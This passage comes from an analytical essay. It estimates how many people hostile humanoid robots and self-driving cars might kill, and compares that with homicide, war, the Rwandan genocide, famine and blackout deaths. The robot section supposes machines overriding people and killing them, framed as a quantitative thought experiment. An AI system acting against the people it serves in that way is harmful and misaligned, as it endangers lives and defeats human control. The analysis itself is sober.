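The assumed values are guesses, and another person could reasonably choose different ones. For cars, the realistic guess is that the computers in one car out of five could override the driver, and that one in fifty of those cars would kill somebody. In the upper limit, the computers in every car could override the driver, and one car in five would kill somebody. Both values for k include people killed outside the car.

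Cars could do far more harm than humanoids, mainly because there are so many more of them. Even in the upper-limit columns, moving cars outnumber humanoids by 100 to 1. They also already have people inside, while a humanoid would first have to find someone to harm.

Within each class, the number of deaths per machine is the most important unknown. It differs between the two columns by a factor of 20 for humanoids and 10 for cars, more than any other value. Neither of the two shares can exceed 100%, and raising both from 50% to 100% in the upper-limit column for humanoids would multiply the deaths by only four. A much larger total would require many more machines or many more deaths per machine.

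Two million deaths would be one of the worst disasters in history, but they would amount to about 0.6% of the American population. If every moving car killed everyone inside it, about 13 million people would die, or 4% of Americans. So Munroe's description of a heavy but not decisive toll is still correct for cars, even under assumptions much worse for people than he would probably have chosen. The worldwide toll would be several times larger, but the world's population is also several times larger than America's.

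### Checking the formula against the drone war

We can compare these guesses with the war in Ukraine. Ukraine's figures for March implied that about 25 drones were made for each Russian casualty. For the year up to 22 June, UNITED24 Media reports a Ukrainian claim of 167,000 casualties, and the same calculation gives about 28 drones per casualty. That means a × r × k was about 0.035 casualties per drone.

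In the table, a × r × k is 0.001 deaths per humanoid for the realistic guess and 0.5 for the upper limit. At the upper limit, an unarmed humanoid would be about 14 times as deadly as a drone that carries explosives and usually has a trained pilot, even if all the drones' casualties are counted as deaths, and many of them survived. That seems far too high. If humanoids caused casualties at the same rate as the drones, 100,000 of them would kill or wound about 3,500 people.

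However, soldiers are harder targets than civilians. They expect an attack, hide in dugouts, and carry guns and jammers. People at a shopping centre have none of these protections and would at first think the robot was part of a show. Ukraine's points scheme also gives units a reason to report as many hits as they can. Even so, the comparison makes it hard to believe that today's humanoids could kill tens of thousands of people.

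### Energy, ammunition and repairs

Part of the reason for the low values of k is that machines carry little energy. If we assume that a humanoid has a one-kilowatt-hour battery and uses 500 watts as it walks, the battery will run out after two hours. That battery holds 3.6 million joules, whereas 50 litres of petrol hold about 1.6 billion, more than 400 times as much. A car's engine wastes most of that energy, but the car can still travel several hundred miles. A crash would probably stop it long before it ran out of fuel.

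Small drones are even more limited by energy, because they use it constantly to stay in the air. An FPV drone also destroys itself in its first attack, so its k cannot exceed the number of people that one small explosion kills. A larger drone that drops bombs could kill more people, but only if somebody reloaded it.

A hostile robot would depend on people for electricity. It might find a charging station and plug itself in, but people could switch off the power. Even if they left it on, engineers would have to keep the power stations running.

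Machines also wear out. NewsGhana reports that China's registry records each humanoid's joint wear, movement accuracy and battery health, which suggests that officials expect these to deteriorate. The IFR lists high maintenance costs among the reasons companies have bought so few humanoids. Driverless cars are much more reliable, but they also need help. Liberal.gr's *Waymo*, a Greek report, says police or firefighters occasionally have to deal with stalled Waymo cars in San Francisco, and Stumpf notes that the company also needs remote operators.

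A Scientific American essay takes this point too far. It cites the computer scientist Jaron Lanier for the claim that the time between computer failures has hardly changed in 40 years, and jokes that a conquered human race need only wait for the next crash. The essay gives no data for the claim. Waymo's cars could not have driven 271 million miles without a driver if their computers had failed as often as a home computer of the 1980s. But people charged, cleaned and repaired those cars, so the mileage doesn't show how long they would last without people.

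### What people would do about it

In Munroe's survey, many people take simple precautions, such as leaving the factory, sitting on the counter or pulling the parking brake. These precautions reduce r and k, and they would work better after the first few minutes, once people knew what was happening. Anyone who heard about the cars would stay out of them and away from the road, so every later hour would have fewer moving cars and fewer people near robots.

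In Munroe's cartoon *Robots*, one character argues that the robots should be afraid. According to explain xkcd, her reasoning is that humans respond aggressively to threats, so a robot that learns to open doors has put itself in danger. The argument is a joke, but it is somewhat plausible when 50,000 humanoids are scattered among eight billion people. A group of adults could push over a 32 kg robot, and a locked door would delay even a much larger one.

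People would be less able to defend themselves against weapons. They cannot outrun an FPV drone, and even trained soldiers often fail to shoot one down. Many hospital patients couldn't run away from any machine. The formula uses averages, so it doesn't show that some people would be in much greater danger than others.

The formula leaves out nuclear weapons because people have to launch them, but a single one could kill more people than all the humanoids in the upper-limit column could.

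### What happens when the numbers grow

All these estimates are for 2026. They are low mainly because there are still few dangerous mobile robots and because people do the maintenance, and both could change. A person could accept every figure in the table and still think Munroe's argument is only temporarily reassuring.

The number of humanoid robots is already growing fast. WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) reports a research firm's forecast that humanoid shipments will reach half a million by 2030. Bank of America expects 1.2 million that year, according to The Straits Times. Forecasts differ even for 2026. The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026) gives a prediction of just over 50,000 shipments, while Zhang reports that China alone expects to make more than 100,000. Analysts and officials who promote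 a new industry tend to be optimistic about it, so the higher forecasts deserve some suspicion.

If Bank of America is right and shipments grow at a steady rate from its estimate of 90,000 in 2026, about 2.4 million humanoids would exist by the end of 2030. This assumes none are scrapped. With the same shares and deaths per machine as before, the realistic guess rises from 50 deaths to 2,400, and the upper limit from 50,000 to 1.2 million. The increase could be larger, because robots in 2030 would probably also be better at finding people.

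Keeping robots charged and repaired could increase deaths more than adding robots would. If a humanoid ran for two hours and then recharged for two, it could complete 180 cycles in a month. A robot that killed 0.1 people per charge would kill 18 in a month, provided that it received spare parts and nobody stopped it. People would certainly try to stop it, so 18 is much too high as a prediction. But recharging and repairs could multiply k by 180, while the forecasts for 2030 multiply the number of humanoids by about 48, so k is the factor to watch.

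A government that wanted to use robots against its own citizens would have mechanics to repair them, as well as electricity and ammunition, so most of the limits Munroe relied on would disappear. This is the danger in his 2018 cartoon. Robots that maintained themselves would also remove those limits, but they would need to run mines, power stations and parts factories as well as charge their own batteries. Until they can, more robots need more people to maintain them. Adding robots could therefore make the first day of an uprising much worse without making it last much longer.

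## How much killing do people do, and what makes them good at it?

Even at the upper limit of 50,000 deaths, a humanoid uprising would kill about an eighth as many people as homicides do in a year, and wars kill hundreds of thousands more. The 2012 commenter was right that people do each other a great deal of damage. But "the best thing by far" for harming a human can mean several things, and the figures support some of those meanings better than others.

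### Homicide

The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) compiles world homicide figures from national police and health records. Its *Intentional Homicide* (2026) defines homicide as unlawfully killing another person with intent to cause death or serious injury. The definition includes terrorist attacks and unlawful killings by police, but generally leaves out killings between soldiers in battle.

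The global homicide rate in 2024 was 5.1 victims per 100,000 people, or 51 per million, down 14% from 5.9 per 100,000 in 2015, according to the UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026*. That is roughly 416,000 victims in a world of about 8.16 billion people. For 2021, UNODC estimated about 458,000 victims, or 52 an hour.

All these totals rely a good deal on estimates, because many countries report irregularly or never. If a country has reported only one year since 2000, UNODC uses that year's rate for every other year. If it has reported none, UNODC generally uses the regional average. The gaps matter most in sub-Saharan Africa, where the estimated rate of 11.7 per 100,000 amounts to about 145,000 victims, more than a third of the world total. If that rate were off by a quarter, the world total would change by about 36,000.

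### Deaths in armed conflict

The Uppsala Conflict Data Program in Sweden (*UCDP*, 2026) counted about 244,600 deaths in 2025 from wars, fights between armed groups such as drug cartels, and deliberate attacks on civilians. That is the second-highest total since the Rwandan genocide of 1994. At least 94,700 of these people died in the war between Russia and Ukraine. Deliberate attacks on civilians killed about 76,500, more than five times as many as in 2024, mainly because of massacres in the Sudanese city of El Fasher. Fights between non-state groups killed about 14,500.

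UCDP counts deaths cautiously. Its coders want some confirmation of each death, and they count only people who died directly from violence, not those who died from the hunger and disease that wars cause. They also revise their totals as reports arrive. Davies, Pettersson and Sollenberg first put the total for 2024 at almost 160,000, but Semafor's *Conflicts at highest level since WWII* (2026) gives it as 187,000. A revision of the same size would raise the 2025 figure to about 286,000.

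*The Underreported Death Toll of Wars* (Vesco, Randahl and colleagues, 2024) asked the coders how far off they thought the recorded numbers were. Their answers implied that the true number was, on average, about double for an event with one recorded death and about 30% higher for an event with 100. They thought the recorded number might be slightly too high for events with more than 23,000 deaths. These are informed opinions, and they don't cover massacres that nobody reported.

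The UN Statistics Division reports 37,163 documented civilian deaths in conflict in 2025, 23% fewer than in 2024, which seems to contradict UCDP's finding of a steep rise in attacks on civilians. The most likely explanation is that the UN's human rights office counts only deaths it can document, and few outsiders could document what happened in El Fasher. The office also could not establish whether another 13,165 victims were civilians.

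Homicide and organised violence together killed roughly 600,000 people in 2024. The two counts overlap a little, since police may record a cartel killing as a homicide while UCDP records it as a conflict death.

### Larger causes of death

Road crashes killed 1.16 million people in 2025, about twice the toll from violence, according to the World Health Organization (WHO) in *Road deaths fall by 21% globally but stronger action is needed* (2026). Tuberculosis killed 1.13 million that year, and 10.6 million people caught it, according to Vidal's *Tuberculose : 1,13 million de morts en 2025* (2026), a French report on WHO's figures. CIDRAP's *Fragile progress on global public health under threat* puts deaths from the three deadliest communicable diseases at 2.47 million in 2024. New diseases can kill many more people. WHO estimates about 22 million excess deaths in the COVID years from 2020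 to 2023, Scientific American (2026) reports. That averages 5.5 million a year, about nine times the toll from violence.

People are not the largest cause of death among people, so anyone who calls them the most effective threat must mean something other than the number of deaths they cause. Tuberculosis kills so many because it infects millions, most of whom survive. A murderer chooses a victim and can adapt to obstacles, for example by trying the window or waiting until morning if the door is locked.

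### Three measures of danger

The simplest measure is total deaths, and people cause far more of them than robots do and fewer than infectious diseases do. But these totals depend heavily on how many people and robots there are. There are roughly 160,000 people for every humanoid robot, so people would probably kill more even if each humanoid were much more dangerous than each person.

Deaths per agent corrects for this by dividing deaths by the number of people or machines that could have caused them. It helps us judge whether adding a thousand robots to a town would make it more dangerous than adding a thousand residents.

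The third measure is the most deaths that one agent or group could cause. In March 2015 Andreas Lubitz, the co-pilot of a Germanwings airliner, locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew into a mountain in the French Alps, killing the 149 other people on board. Twelve men flew on the bomber that attacked Hiroshima in August 1945, and their bomb killed between 70,000 and 140,000 people by the end of that year. A factory robot bolted to the floor can rarely kill more than the one worker within its reach.

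Lubitz and the bomber's crew needed machines that other people had built. More than 100,000 people worked on the American atomic bomb project, so it would be misleading to divide Hiroshima's deaths among only the twelve crew members. One person acting alone, with nothing that other people had made, could probably kill a handful of people at most.

### Homicides per person and deaths per robot

To estimate deaths per American robot from Layne's 41 deaths over 26 years, we need the average number of robots in American factories between 1992 and 2017. The number of robots grew from roughly 50,000 to roughly 260,000, so 150,000 is a reasonable guess for the average.

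41 deaths ÷ 26 years ≈ 1.6 deaths a year

1.6 deaths ÷ 0.15 million robots ≈ 10 deaths a year per million robots

The world's homicide rate of 51 per million people is only about five times as high. For a fairer comparison, the table uses American homicides over the same period, in rounded figures.

| United States, 1992–2017 | Homicides | Robot-related deaths at work | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths a year | 17,000 | 1.6 | About 10,000 to 1 |
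| Deaths a year per million people or robots | 60 | 10 | About 6 to 1 |

The gap in totals is therefore more than a thousand times as large as the gap per unit. The per-unit ratio depends on the guess about the number of robots. It would be about 4 to 1 with an average of 100,000 robots and about 10 to 1 with 250,000, both far below 10,000 to 1.

The comparison does not adjust for how much time people and robots spend near potential victims. Most people spend hours a day close to others, while a robot behind a fence works alone. If a person spent five hours a day within reach of somebody else, and a robot had somebody within reach for one hour a week, robots would be about six times as deadly as people per hour of contact. These hours are invented, but they show that fences could be the whole reason people kill at a higher rate than robots.

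Intent distorts the comparison in the other direction, because the table compares murders with accidents. By Ukraine's claims, armed drones kill or wound about 35,000 Russians for every million drones made, so the 6 to 1 ratio doesn't reflect a fixed difference between human nature and machinery.

### What a person brings to violence

People have easy access to each other. The UN Statistics Division reports that partners or relatives committed almost 60% of the killings of women in 2024 and 11% of the killings of men. Since four-fifths of all victims were men, about a fifth of all homicides took place within couples and families. These killers often had a key, and the victim often trusted them. They didn't need to search a building or recognise a stranger, the tasks Munroe expected robots to fail at.

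People also need little equipment to kill. In 2021 killers used firearms in about 75% of homicides in the Americas, but only 17% in Europe and 18% in Asia, according to UNODC's *Fifty-two people lost their lives to homicide globally every hour*. Other methods in UNODC's classification include blades, blunt objects, cars, poison, strangling, drowning and pushing somebody off a high place. People can do most of these by hand without any training, whereas a robot that can hold a kitchen knife might need new software to smother somebody with a pillow.

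People can also keep going for a long time. An adult uses about 10 million joules a day, or 2.8 kilowatt-hours, and can get it from the food in almost any kitchen. A humanoid that needs 500 watts to walk would use that much in under six hours. Even without food, most adults can survive for weeks on body fat.

Small injuries heal by themselves, and a man with a cut arm or a cracked rib can often carry on. But a bullet wound may keep a soldier in hospital for months, whereas a mechanic with the right part could replace a robot's arm in an afternoon. Soldiers are also slow to replace, because a person takes about 18 years to grow up.

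Even so, a lone person is not very dangerous to a crowd, because he has to sleep and a few determined adults can hold him down. The largest mass killings in history needed many people acting together, often with simple weapons.

### Rwanda, 1994

On the evening of 6 April 1994, somebody shot down the plane carrying Rwanda's president, Juvénal Habyarimana, as it approached the capital, Kigali. Historians still dispute who did it. Within hours, soldiers and militiamen began killing opposition politicians and members of the Tutsi minority. The killing lasted about 100 days, until a mainly Tutsi rebel army defeated the government.

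Alison Des Forges, who investigated the genocide for Human Rights Watch, estimated in *Leave None to Tell the Story* (1999) that at least 500,000 Tutsi had died. The UN commonly uses a figure of 800,000, and Rwanda's government says more than a million. The two lower figures work out at 5,000 to 8,000 deaths a day in a country of about seven million people. UCDP's worldwide count for 2025 comes to about 670 a day. Researchers can get some idea of Rwanda's total from mass graves, but, as Vesco and colleagues note, they can't necessarily link the dead to particular incidents or perpetrators.

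Most of the weapons used in the Rwandan genocide were farm tools and clubs. The economist Philip Verwimp studied records of about 59,000 victims in Kibuye prefecture and found that just over half were killed with machetes and about 15% with firearms. These figures understate the role of guns. Thousands of Tutsi had taken refuge in churches, schools and stadiums, and some of them fought back with stones. Soldiers and police often broke their resistance with rifles and grenades before crowds with machetes moved in.

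The political scientist Scott Straus interviewed 210 convicted perpetrators of the Rwandan genocide. In *The Order of Genocide* (2006), he estimated that between 175,000 and 210,000 people took part in the violence. That is fewer than five deaths per perpetrator if 800,000 people died, and about two or three if 500,000 did. A few perpetrators killed far more, but the genocide was fast mainly because so many people were killing at once. Any explanation of its speed therefore has to account for how so many joined in within weeks.

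People took part in Rwanda's genocide largely because the government recruited them. Théoneste Bagosora, a retired colonel who ran the defence minister's office, took a leading part in the first days. The Presidential Guard murdered the moderate prime minister, Agathe Uwilingiyimana, on 7 April. Her replacement, Jean Kambanda, later pleaded guilty to genocide before an international tribunal. It is less certain how far these men had planned the genocide, because the tribunal convicted Bagosora of genocide but acquitted him of conspiring to commit it before 6 April.

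Orders went from Rwanda's interim government to prefects, then to mayors, then to the councillors who knew every household on a hill. Officials already called men out regularly for unpaid communal work such as clearing ditches, and they used the same system to assemble search parties. Neighbours already knew who was Tutsi, and men at roadblocks could check strangers' identity cards, which stated whether the holder was Hutu or Tutsi.

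Butare prefecture shows how much the officials mattered. Its prefect, Jean-Baptiste Habyalimana, the only Tutsi in such a post, kept most of the area fairly calm for almost two weeks. The government dismissed him on 17 April. Two days later the interim president, Théodore Sindikubwabo, told people in a speech there to get to "work", which listeners understood as killing. Large massacres followed within days. Local people had the same machetes and neighbours as before, but their instructions had changed. The government also sent soldiers and militiamen, so the speech was not the only cause.

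Radio's role is more controversial. Presenters on RTLM, a private station with close ties to the regime, called Tutsi "cockroaches", read out names and described where people were hiding. Rwanda's hills blocked the signal in some villages and not in others, and by comparing them the economist David Yanagizawa-Drott estimated in 2014 that the broadcasts accounted for about 10% of participation in the violence. Straus also thought the effect was small, because most of the men he interviewed said that officials or neighbours had recruited them face to face. RTLM probably did more to help people who were already killing, by telling them whom to look for and assuring them that the authorities approved.

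### Reluctance to kill

Many of Straus's interviewees said they had joined in because they feared other Hutu would punish them if they refused. They had been convicted, so they had an obvious reason to say this. But other researchers have also argued that most people find it hard to kill at close range.

*Violence* (2008), by the sociologist Randall Collins, makes the most detailed case that people find violence difficult. It draws on photographs, videos and eyewitness accounts of fights. Collins found that most confrontations end in shouting and shoving. The fights that do happen are usually brief and clumsy, and even police officers often miss when they shoot at short distances. Collins attributes this more to the tension people feel when they face an opponent than to conscience. Attackers get round the tension by outnumbering a weak victim, striking from behind or from far away, or drawing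 on the encouragement of a crowd. A search party in Rwanda that found one family in a banana grove had several of these advantages.

Collins used a famous claim by S. L. A. Marshall, an American army historian. In *Men Against Fire* (1947) Marshall wrote that only 15% to 25% of American riflemen in the Second World War fired at the enemy in a given battle. He said he had learned this from group interviews with infantry companies shortly after combat. The US Army took him seriously, and trainers began to use man-shaped targets to make shooting more automatic.

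Marshall's evidence has not held up well. In 1988 the historian Roger Spiller reported that Marshall's surviving notebooks contained no sign that he had collected statistics on who fired. An officer who had accompanied him to many interviews could not recall him asking about it. The historian Robert Engen later studied questionnaires from Canadian infantry officers of the same war and found more complaints about men firing too much than too little. Even if Marshall's 15% were right, soldiers might have held their fire because they could see nobody, or because a shot would give away their position. The figure is therefore poor evidence of reluctance, though Collins's argument doesn't depend on it.

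Reluctance also doesn't always prevent a massacre. *Ordinary Men* (1992), by the historian Christopher Browning, describes how a German police battalion was ordered in July 1942 to shoot the Jews of Józefów, a Polish village. The commander, in tears that morning, offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it. Only about a dozen out of nearly 500 stepped forward at first. More dropped out or avoided shooting during the day, and many of those who carried on were badly shaken, but by evening the battalion had killed about 1,500 people.

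### Why killing rates vary so much

Killing is far more common in some places than in others. In 2024 the homicide rate in Latin America and the Caribbean was 19.3 per 100,000 people, about 21 times the 0.9 in eastern and south-eastern Asia, according to the UN Statistics Division's *Peace, justice and strong institutions*. Haiti's rate rose sharply after 2020. Wars make the totals vary even more. Deaths from organized violence halved from 310,000 in 2022 to 154,000 in 2023, according to *Organized Violence 1989–2023, and the Prevalence of Organized Crime Groups*, by Davies, Engström and colleagues.

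The global homicide rate fell by about a quarter between 2000 and 2024. It was 6.9 per 100,000 in 2000, according to UNODC figures reported by Professional Security. The criminologist Manuel Eisner estimated that western European homicide rates in the late Middle Ages were at least ten times those of the late twentieth century. Better medicine explains part of the fall, because surgeons now save people who would once have died of stab wounds. The psychologist Steven Pinker has argued that war has declined too, but Semafor notes that anthropologists dispute this.

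These differences must come mainly from things such as police, courts, gangs, weapons and governments, because human bodies vary too little to explain them. A Japanese man has the same hands and endurance as a Jamaican, and people have barely changed physically since the Middle Ages.

### The body or the organisation?

An army at war kills far more people per member than the general population does, so the advantage doesn't lie in the individual body. Suppose Russia and Ukraine together had 1.5 million soldiers at war in 2025. UCDP's count of 94,700 deaths would then be about 63,000 per million soldiers, more than 1,200 times the world's homicide rate. Soldiers are younger and fitter than the average person, but that couldn't plausibly explain a thousandfold difference. They also had weapons, supplies and orders, and an enemy who was trying to kill them.

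Individuals still do a lot of the killing, without needing an organisation. Organised crime accounted for about 22% of homicides in 2021, according to UNODC. If that share held in 2024, gangs and other organised criminals killed about 92,000 people that year. Adding the 187,000 conflict deaths gives 279,000, a little under half of all violent deaths. Partners, relatives, robbers and people in quarrels committed most of the other killings.

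Murder is therefore possible almost anywhere because of what the human body can do, but some people can kill thousands because they have organisation and weapons. The commenter's phrase "another human" describes the first kind of violence well but the second poorly. In Butare, dismissing one official and sending in soldiers affected the death toll more than anyone's strength or stamina did.

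## Would people kill each other if the machines they depend on stopped?

In Rwanda, officials recruited the killers, but the 2012 commenter whom Appel quoted thought that shortages alone could make people kill each other. The commenter argued that food, power and money depend on machines, and that without machines farmers could not feed the present population, so people would kill each other for what was left. The commenter expected this to happen fast, with too little food if farm machinery stopped "for a short time" and riots "in short order" if the power failed.

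### Farming without electricity, fuel or fertiliser

A worldwide loss of electricity would stop the factories that make fertiliser, pesticides and diesel. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) estimates how this would affect harvests of maize, rice, soya and wheat, which together supply 57% of the calories people eat. The researchers divided the world's farmland into cells about nine kilometres across. They fitted a statistical model that relates each cell's yield around 2010 to its climate and soil, and to the nitrogen, pesticides, irrigation and machinery that farmers use there. They then reduced these inputs to what would be left after the power failed, and calculated the new yields.

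Farmers could still run their tractors in the first year, because the world's diesel stocks are equivalent to about 147 million tonnes of oil and farming uses about 111 million tonnes' worth of oil products a year. But electric irrigation pumps would stop at once, and farmers would have only about a tenth of their usual fertiliser. Once the stocks ran out, farmers would have no fuel, pesticides or factory-made fertiliser, and would plough with cattle.

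| Crop | Fall in yield in the first year | Fall in yield once stocks are gone |
|---|---|---|
| Maize | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soya | 15% | 42% |
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |

Crop yields would fall most where farming is most industrialised. They would eventually drop by almost 48% in North America and about 26% in Africa, and could drop by 75% in parts of central Europe.

Moersdorf and colleagues think the real losses would probably be larger, because they had no usable data on seeds or farmers' skills. Most maize grows from hybrid seed that farmers buy every year, and few farmers in rich countries know how to work with oxen. In the model, rice also yielded over 10% more without pesticides, which the researchers suspect is due to poor data. An earlier estimate, based on yields before industrial farming, put the overall fall at 60%.

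Losing half the harvest would not necessarily starve half of humanity, because much of what farmers grow never reaches people as food. Emily Cassidy and colleagues calculated in 2013 that people eat 55% of the world's crop calories directly. Farm animals eat another 36%, but only about 12% of those calories come back as meat, milk and eggs, which adds 4% of the total. People get about 59 of every 100 calories grown. If yields fell by 45%, 55 of those 100 calories would remain, which is nearly enough if people ate the animals' share themselves. If yields fell by 60%, 40 would remain, or about two-thirds of what people eat now.

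These calculations assume that everyone shares the food evenly and that none of it spoils on the way. Moersdorf and colleagues also assume that some transport keeps working. Without diesel, little of a wheat surplus in Kansas would reach Cairo, or even Chicago. A worldwide failure that lasted more than a year would therefore probably starve many people, and the commenter's second step holds for a failure of that length.

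A short stoppage would not use up the world's food reserves, which would last four to seven months, and a week without tractors would do serious damage only at sowing or harvest time. But shops hold little of that food, so a city could go hungry within weeks while grain sat in distant silos. Water is more urgent, since people die after a few days without it and most cities pump it with electricity.

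Research on other food disasters doesn't settle how well people would cope if the machines stopped. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) examines whether the United States could feed itself without outdoor crops, but assumes that infrastructure is undamaged. In the commenter's scenario, the infrastructure has stopped working, though the fields are undamaged.

### Could machines set every bank balance to zero?

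The commenter considered money "probably the most important thing" that machines could take away. But banks keep a list of payments as well as each account's balance. If a program changed a balance to zero, staff could recalculate it from an earlier balance and the payments made since. They would also notice the change quickly, because a bank records deposits as money it owes, and the two sides of its accounts would no longer match.

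An attacker would therefore have to destroy the list too, and there are several copies of it. Large banks copy transactions to a second data centre as they happen. This protects them against fire but not sabotage, because the system would copy a malicious deletion too, so banks also keep backups offline or in a form that nobody can alter. In the United States, banks in a scheme called Sheltered Harbor store a protected copy of their customers' accounts every night. Other banks, card companies, employers and customers who keep their statements also have records of many of the same payments.

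An attack in Iran came close to what the commenter imagined, at least for two banks. On 17 June 2025, during the war with Israel, hackers destroyed data at Bank Sepah and Pasargad Bank. The group Predatory Sparrow claimed responsibility for the attack on Sepah, according to Fortune (2025). In Iran International's *Wartime cyberattack wiped data from two major Iranian banks, expert says* (2025), Hamidreza Amouzegar, an engineer at Dotin, which supplies software to Iranian banks, said that the backup site had failed too. He added that Sepah handled over a billion transactions a month, so losing one day's records meant losing more than 30 million.

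Pasargad had already installed an emergency system and restored limited services within two days. Sepah had to rebuild its systems from partial offline backups, and its cards started working again by 20 June. Amouzegar dates Sepah's full recovery to 27 June, but Iran International reported two days later that online banking and cash machines at both banks were still mostly not working. Amouzegar works for a company involved in the repair, so he may have overstated its speed. Customers lost access to their money for days or weeks, and the offline backups kept the loss from becoming permanent.

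Long interruptions are the more realistic danger. During the Iberian blackout of April 2025, people could not pay for food or for their tickets home, according to The Local's *How much money Spain recommends you keep at home for emergencies* (2026). In *Keep calm and carry cash*, a European Central Bank study of four crises, Faella and Zamora-Pérez (2025) argue that cash is valuable in an emergency partly because it works offline. The Bank of Spain now advises keeping €70 to €100 per person at home, but €100 would not last a family very long.

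People can also improvise. A strike closed most of Ireland's banks for over six months in 1970, and customers kept paying with cheques that no bank could process. Shopkeepers and publicans, who knew their customers, judged whose cheques to trust. The economist Antoin Murphy found that the economy suffered surprisingly little. But Ireland was a small country where many people knew each other, and everyone expected the banks to reopen with their records intact. People might not manage as well if they were strangers to each other and the records were lost.

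### What people died of in Texas and Spain

In February 2021, a storm froze power plants and gas equipment in Texas just as people were turning up their heating. The grid operator ordered blackouts of 20,000 megawatts to keep the grid from collapsing. FERC (2021), the federal energy regulator, reports that more than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days. *Changing sensitivity to cold weather in Texas power demand* puts the number at roughly 12 million. FERC's figure may count homes and businesses rather than people, since an average of 2.7 people in each would explain the difference.

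The Texas Department of State Health Services (2021) confirmed 246 deaths from the storm. Insurance Journal (2022) reports that cold killed 161 people, 125 of whom were 60 or older. Another 25 died when an existing illness got worse, for example because they could not get dialysis or oxygen. Road accidents killed 22, carbon monoxide 19, fires 10 and falls nine. These categories account for all 246 deaths, and none of them is homicide.

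The department's count includes no killings, but it could have missed some. The department looked for death certificates that mentioned the storm or gave a cause it would expect in one, such as hypothermia. If one man had shot another over a generator, police would have recorded a homicide, but the department might never have connected it with the blackout. Svitek (2022) cites a BuzzFeed estimate that the true number of deaths was four or five times the state's count at the time, or about 600 to 750. Most of the missing deaths were probably from illness, since a cold house's part in a heart attack is easy to overlook. But some of the 246 would have died even with the power on, including many of those who crashed on icy roads.

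The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 was much larger but shorter, and it happened in mild weather. It began at 12:33, affected more than 50 million people in Spain, Portugal and nearby areas, and lasted about ten hours. Officials confirmed seven deaths in Spain and one in Portugal. Carbon monoxide or fire killed four of the eight, after people had improvised light, heat or power.

Two teams then looked for deaths that nobody had linked to the blackout. Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026), in *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, used death records from 2010 to 2024 to predict how many people would have died without the blackout. They found 167 more deaths than expected in Spain over three days, with a plausible range of 28 to 300, and no clear increase in Portugal. More than half of the extra deaths in Spain were among women over 84. García-García, León-Gómez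 and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*, estimated 147 extra deaths in Spain, but their range of −35 to 330 includes zero. Eleven of the other 161 three-day periods they examined had a larger excess, so chance could explain the extra deaths they estimated for the blackout.

Neither team had data on causes of death. A rise among very old women suggests failures of care or medical equipment much more than fights over food, because victims of violence are usually younger men. Konstantinoudis and Riou found no clear excess over the whole week, possibly because the blackout brought some deaths forward by only a few days. The 2003 blackout in the New York area was more harmful. A study that Konstantinoudis and Riou cite linked it to a rise of about 122% in accidental deaths and 25% in other deaths.

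### The first days of a disaster

Most people in Spain stayed calm. Alicante Today reports that some shops considered the supermarket queues longer than during the COVID panic buying, but that there were very few stories of looting. Vigoé reports that a government official in the province of Pontevedra called the night one of "absolute normality". Officials like to praise the public after an emergency. Pontevedra also had 91 police patrols out that night, so its calm is not evidence of how people would behave without police.

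Sociologists have reported similar behaviour since the 1950s. In *Conventional Beliefs and Counterintuitive Realities* (2008), Enrico Quarantelli summarised decades of fieldwork and concluded that panic is rare, that survivors do much of the early rescue work, and that looting is uncommon after natural disasters in countries such as the United States. People generally keep to the roles they had before, so parents look for their children and nurses go to work. Sammy Zahran and colleagues found in 2009 that reported crime in Florida tended to fall after disasters, although reports of domestic violence rose.

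After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in August 2005, news reports exaggerated the violence among the thousands of people sheltering in the Superdome and the convention centre, so the disaster seemed at first to contradict this research. The reports described murders and gang violence, but officials later found ten bodies at the two sites, and apparently only one was a murder victim. *Metaphors Matter* (Tierney, Bevc and Kuligowski, 2006) argued that the exaggerated reports led officials to treat survivors as criminals. The mayor took about 1,500 police officers off rescue work to deal with looters. Fear of violence also caused some of the violence that did happen. On 4 September, police shot six unarmed people on the Danziger Bridge and killed two of them.

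The commenter's prediction of riots sometimes comes true. New York lost power for about 25 hours in July 1977, during a heatwave and high unemployment. Looters and arsonists damaged more than 1,600 shops, and police arrested about 3,800 people. After Hurricane Hugo struck the Caribbean island of St Croix in 1989, looting was so widespread that Quarantelli treated it as a major exception. He pointed to the island's extreme inequality and to its police, some of whom joined in. But few people died by violence in either place, and New York's blackouts of 1965 and 2003 were largely peaceful. A power failure can set off riots in a city already close to rioting, but it rarely makes people kill each other within days.

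This research is a poor guide to a long or worldwide failure. Most of the disasters in it were local, and survivors could expect food and water from outside. If machines stopped everywhere, no outside help would come, and people who shared food in the first week might refuse to in the fifth.

### Months and years of hunger

Cuba and North Korea both lost much of their imported fuel and fertiliser when the Soviet bloc collapsed, so they are the closest we have to a real test of the farming model. Manuel Franco and colleagues reported in 2007 that the average Cuban's food intake fell from about 2,900 calories a day in 1988 to about 1,860 in 1993. Cubans lost weight, and tens of thousands developed a nerve disease linked to poor diet, but there was no mass starvation. North Korea also had severe floods, and the demographers Daniel Goodkind and Loraine West estimated that its famine killed between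 600,000 and a million people in the second half of the 1990s. Hungry people did not start killing each other in large numbers in either country. Both governments kept control of the police and much of the food, and would probably have crushed any serious unrest.

The German army cut off Leningrad in September 1941, and perhaps 800,000 civilians died before the siege ended in January 1944, most of them from hunger. At the worst point, office workers, children and people without jobs received 125 grams of bread a day. Soviet police recorded about 1,200 murders for ration cards in the first half of 1942, when up to 100,000 people a month were dying. Even if the police missed nine murders out of ten, murder would account for only a few per cent of the deaths. According to the economic historian Cormac Ó Gráda, theft and protest commonly increase early in a famine, then decline as people become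 too weak.

Killing is more common where the state has collapsed. After Somalia's government fell in 1991, militias fought over the capital, Mogadishu, and later stole food aid to feed their fighters and to sell. The human rights group Africa Watch estimated that fighting killed about 14,000 people in Mogadishu in roughly four months. The famine that followed killed 200,000 or more, mainly through hunger and disease. This is one of the best examples for the commenter's view because armed men fought over food.

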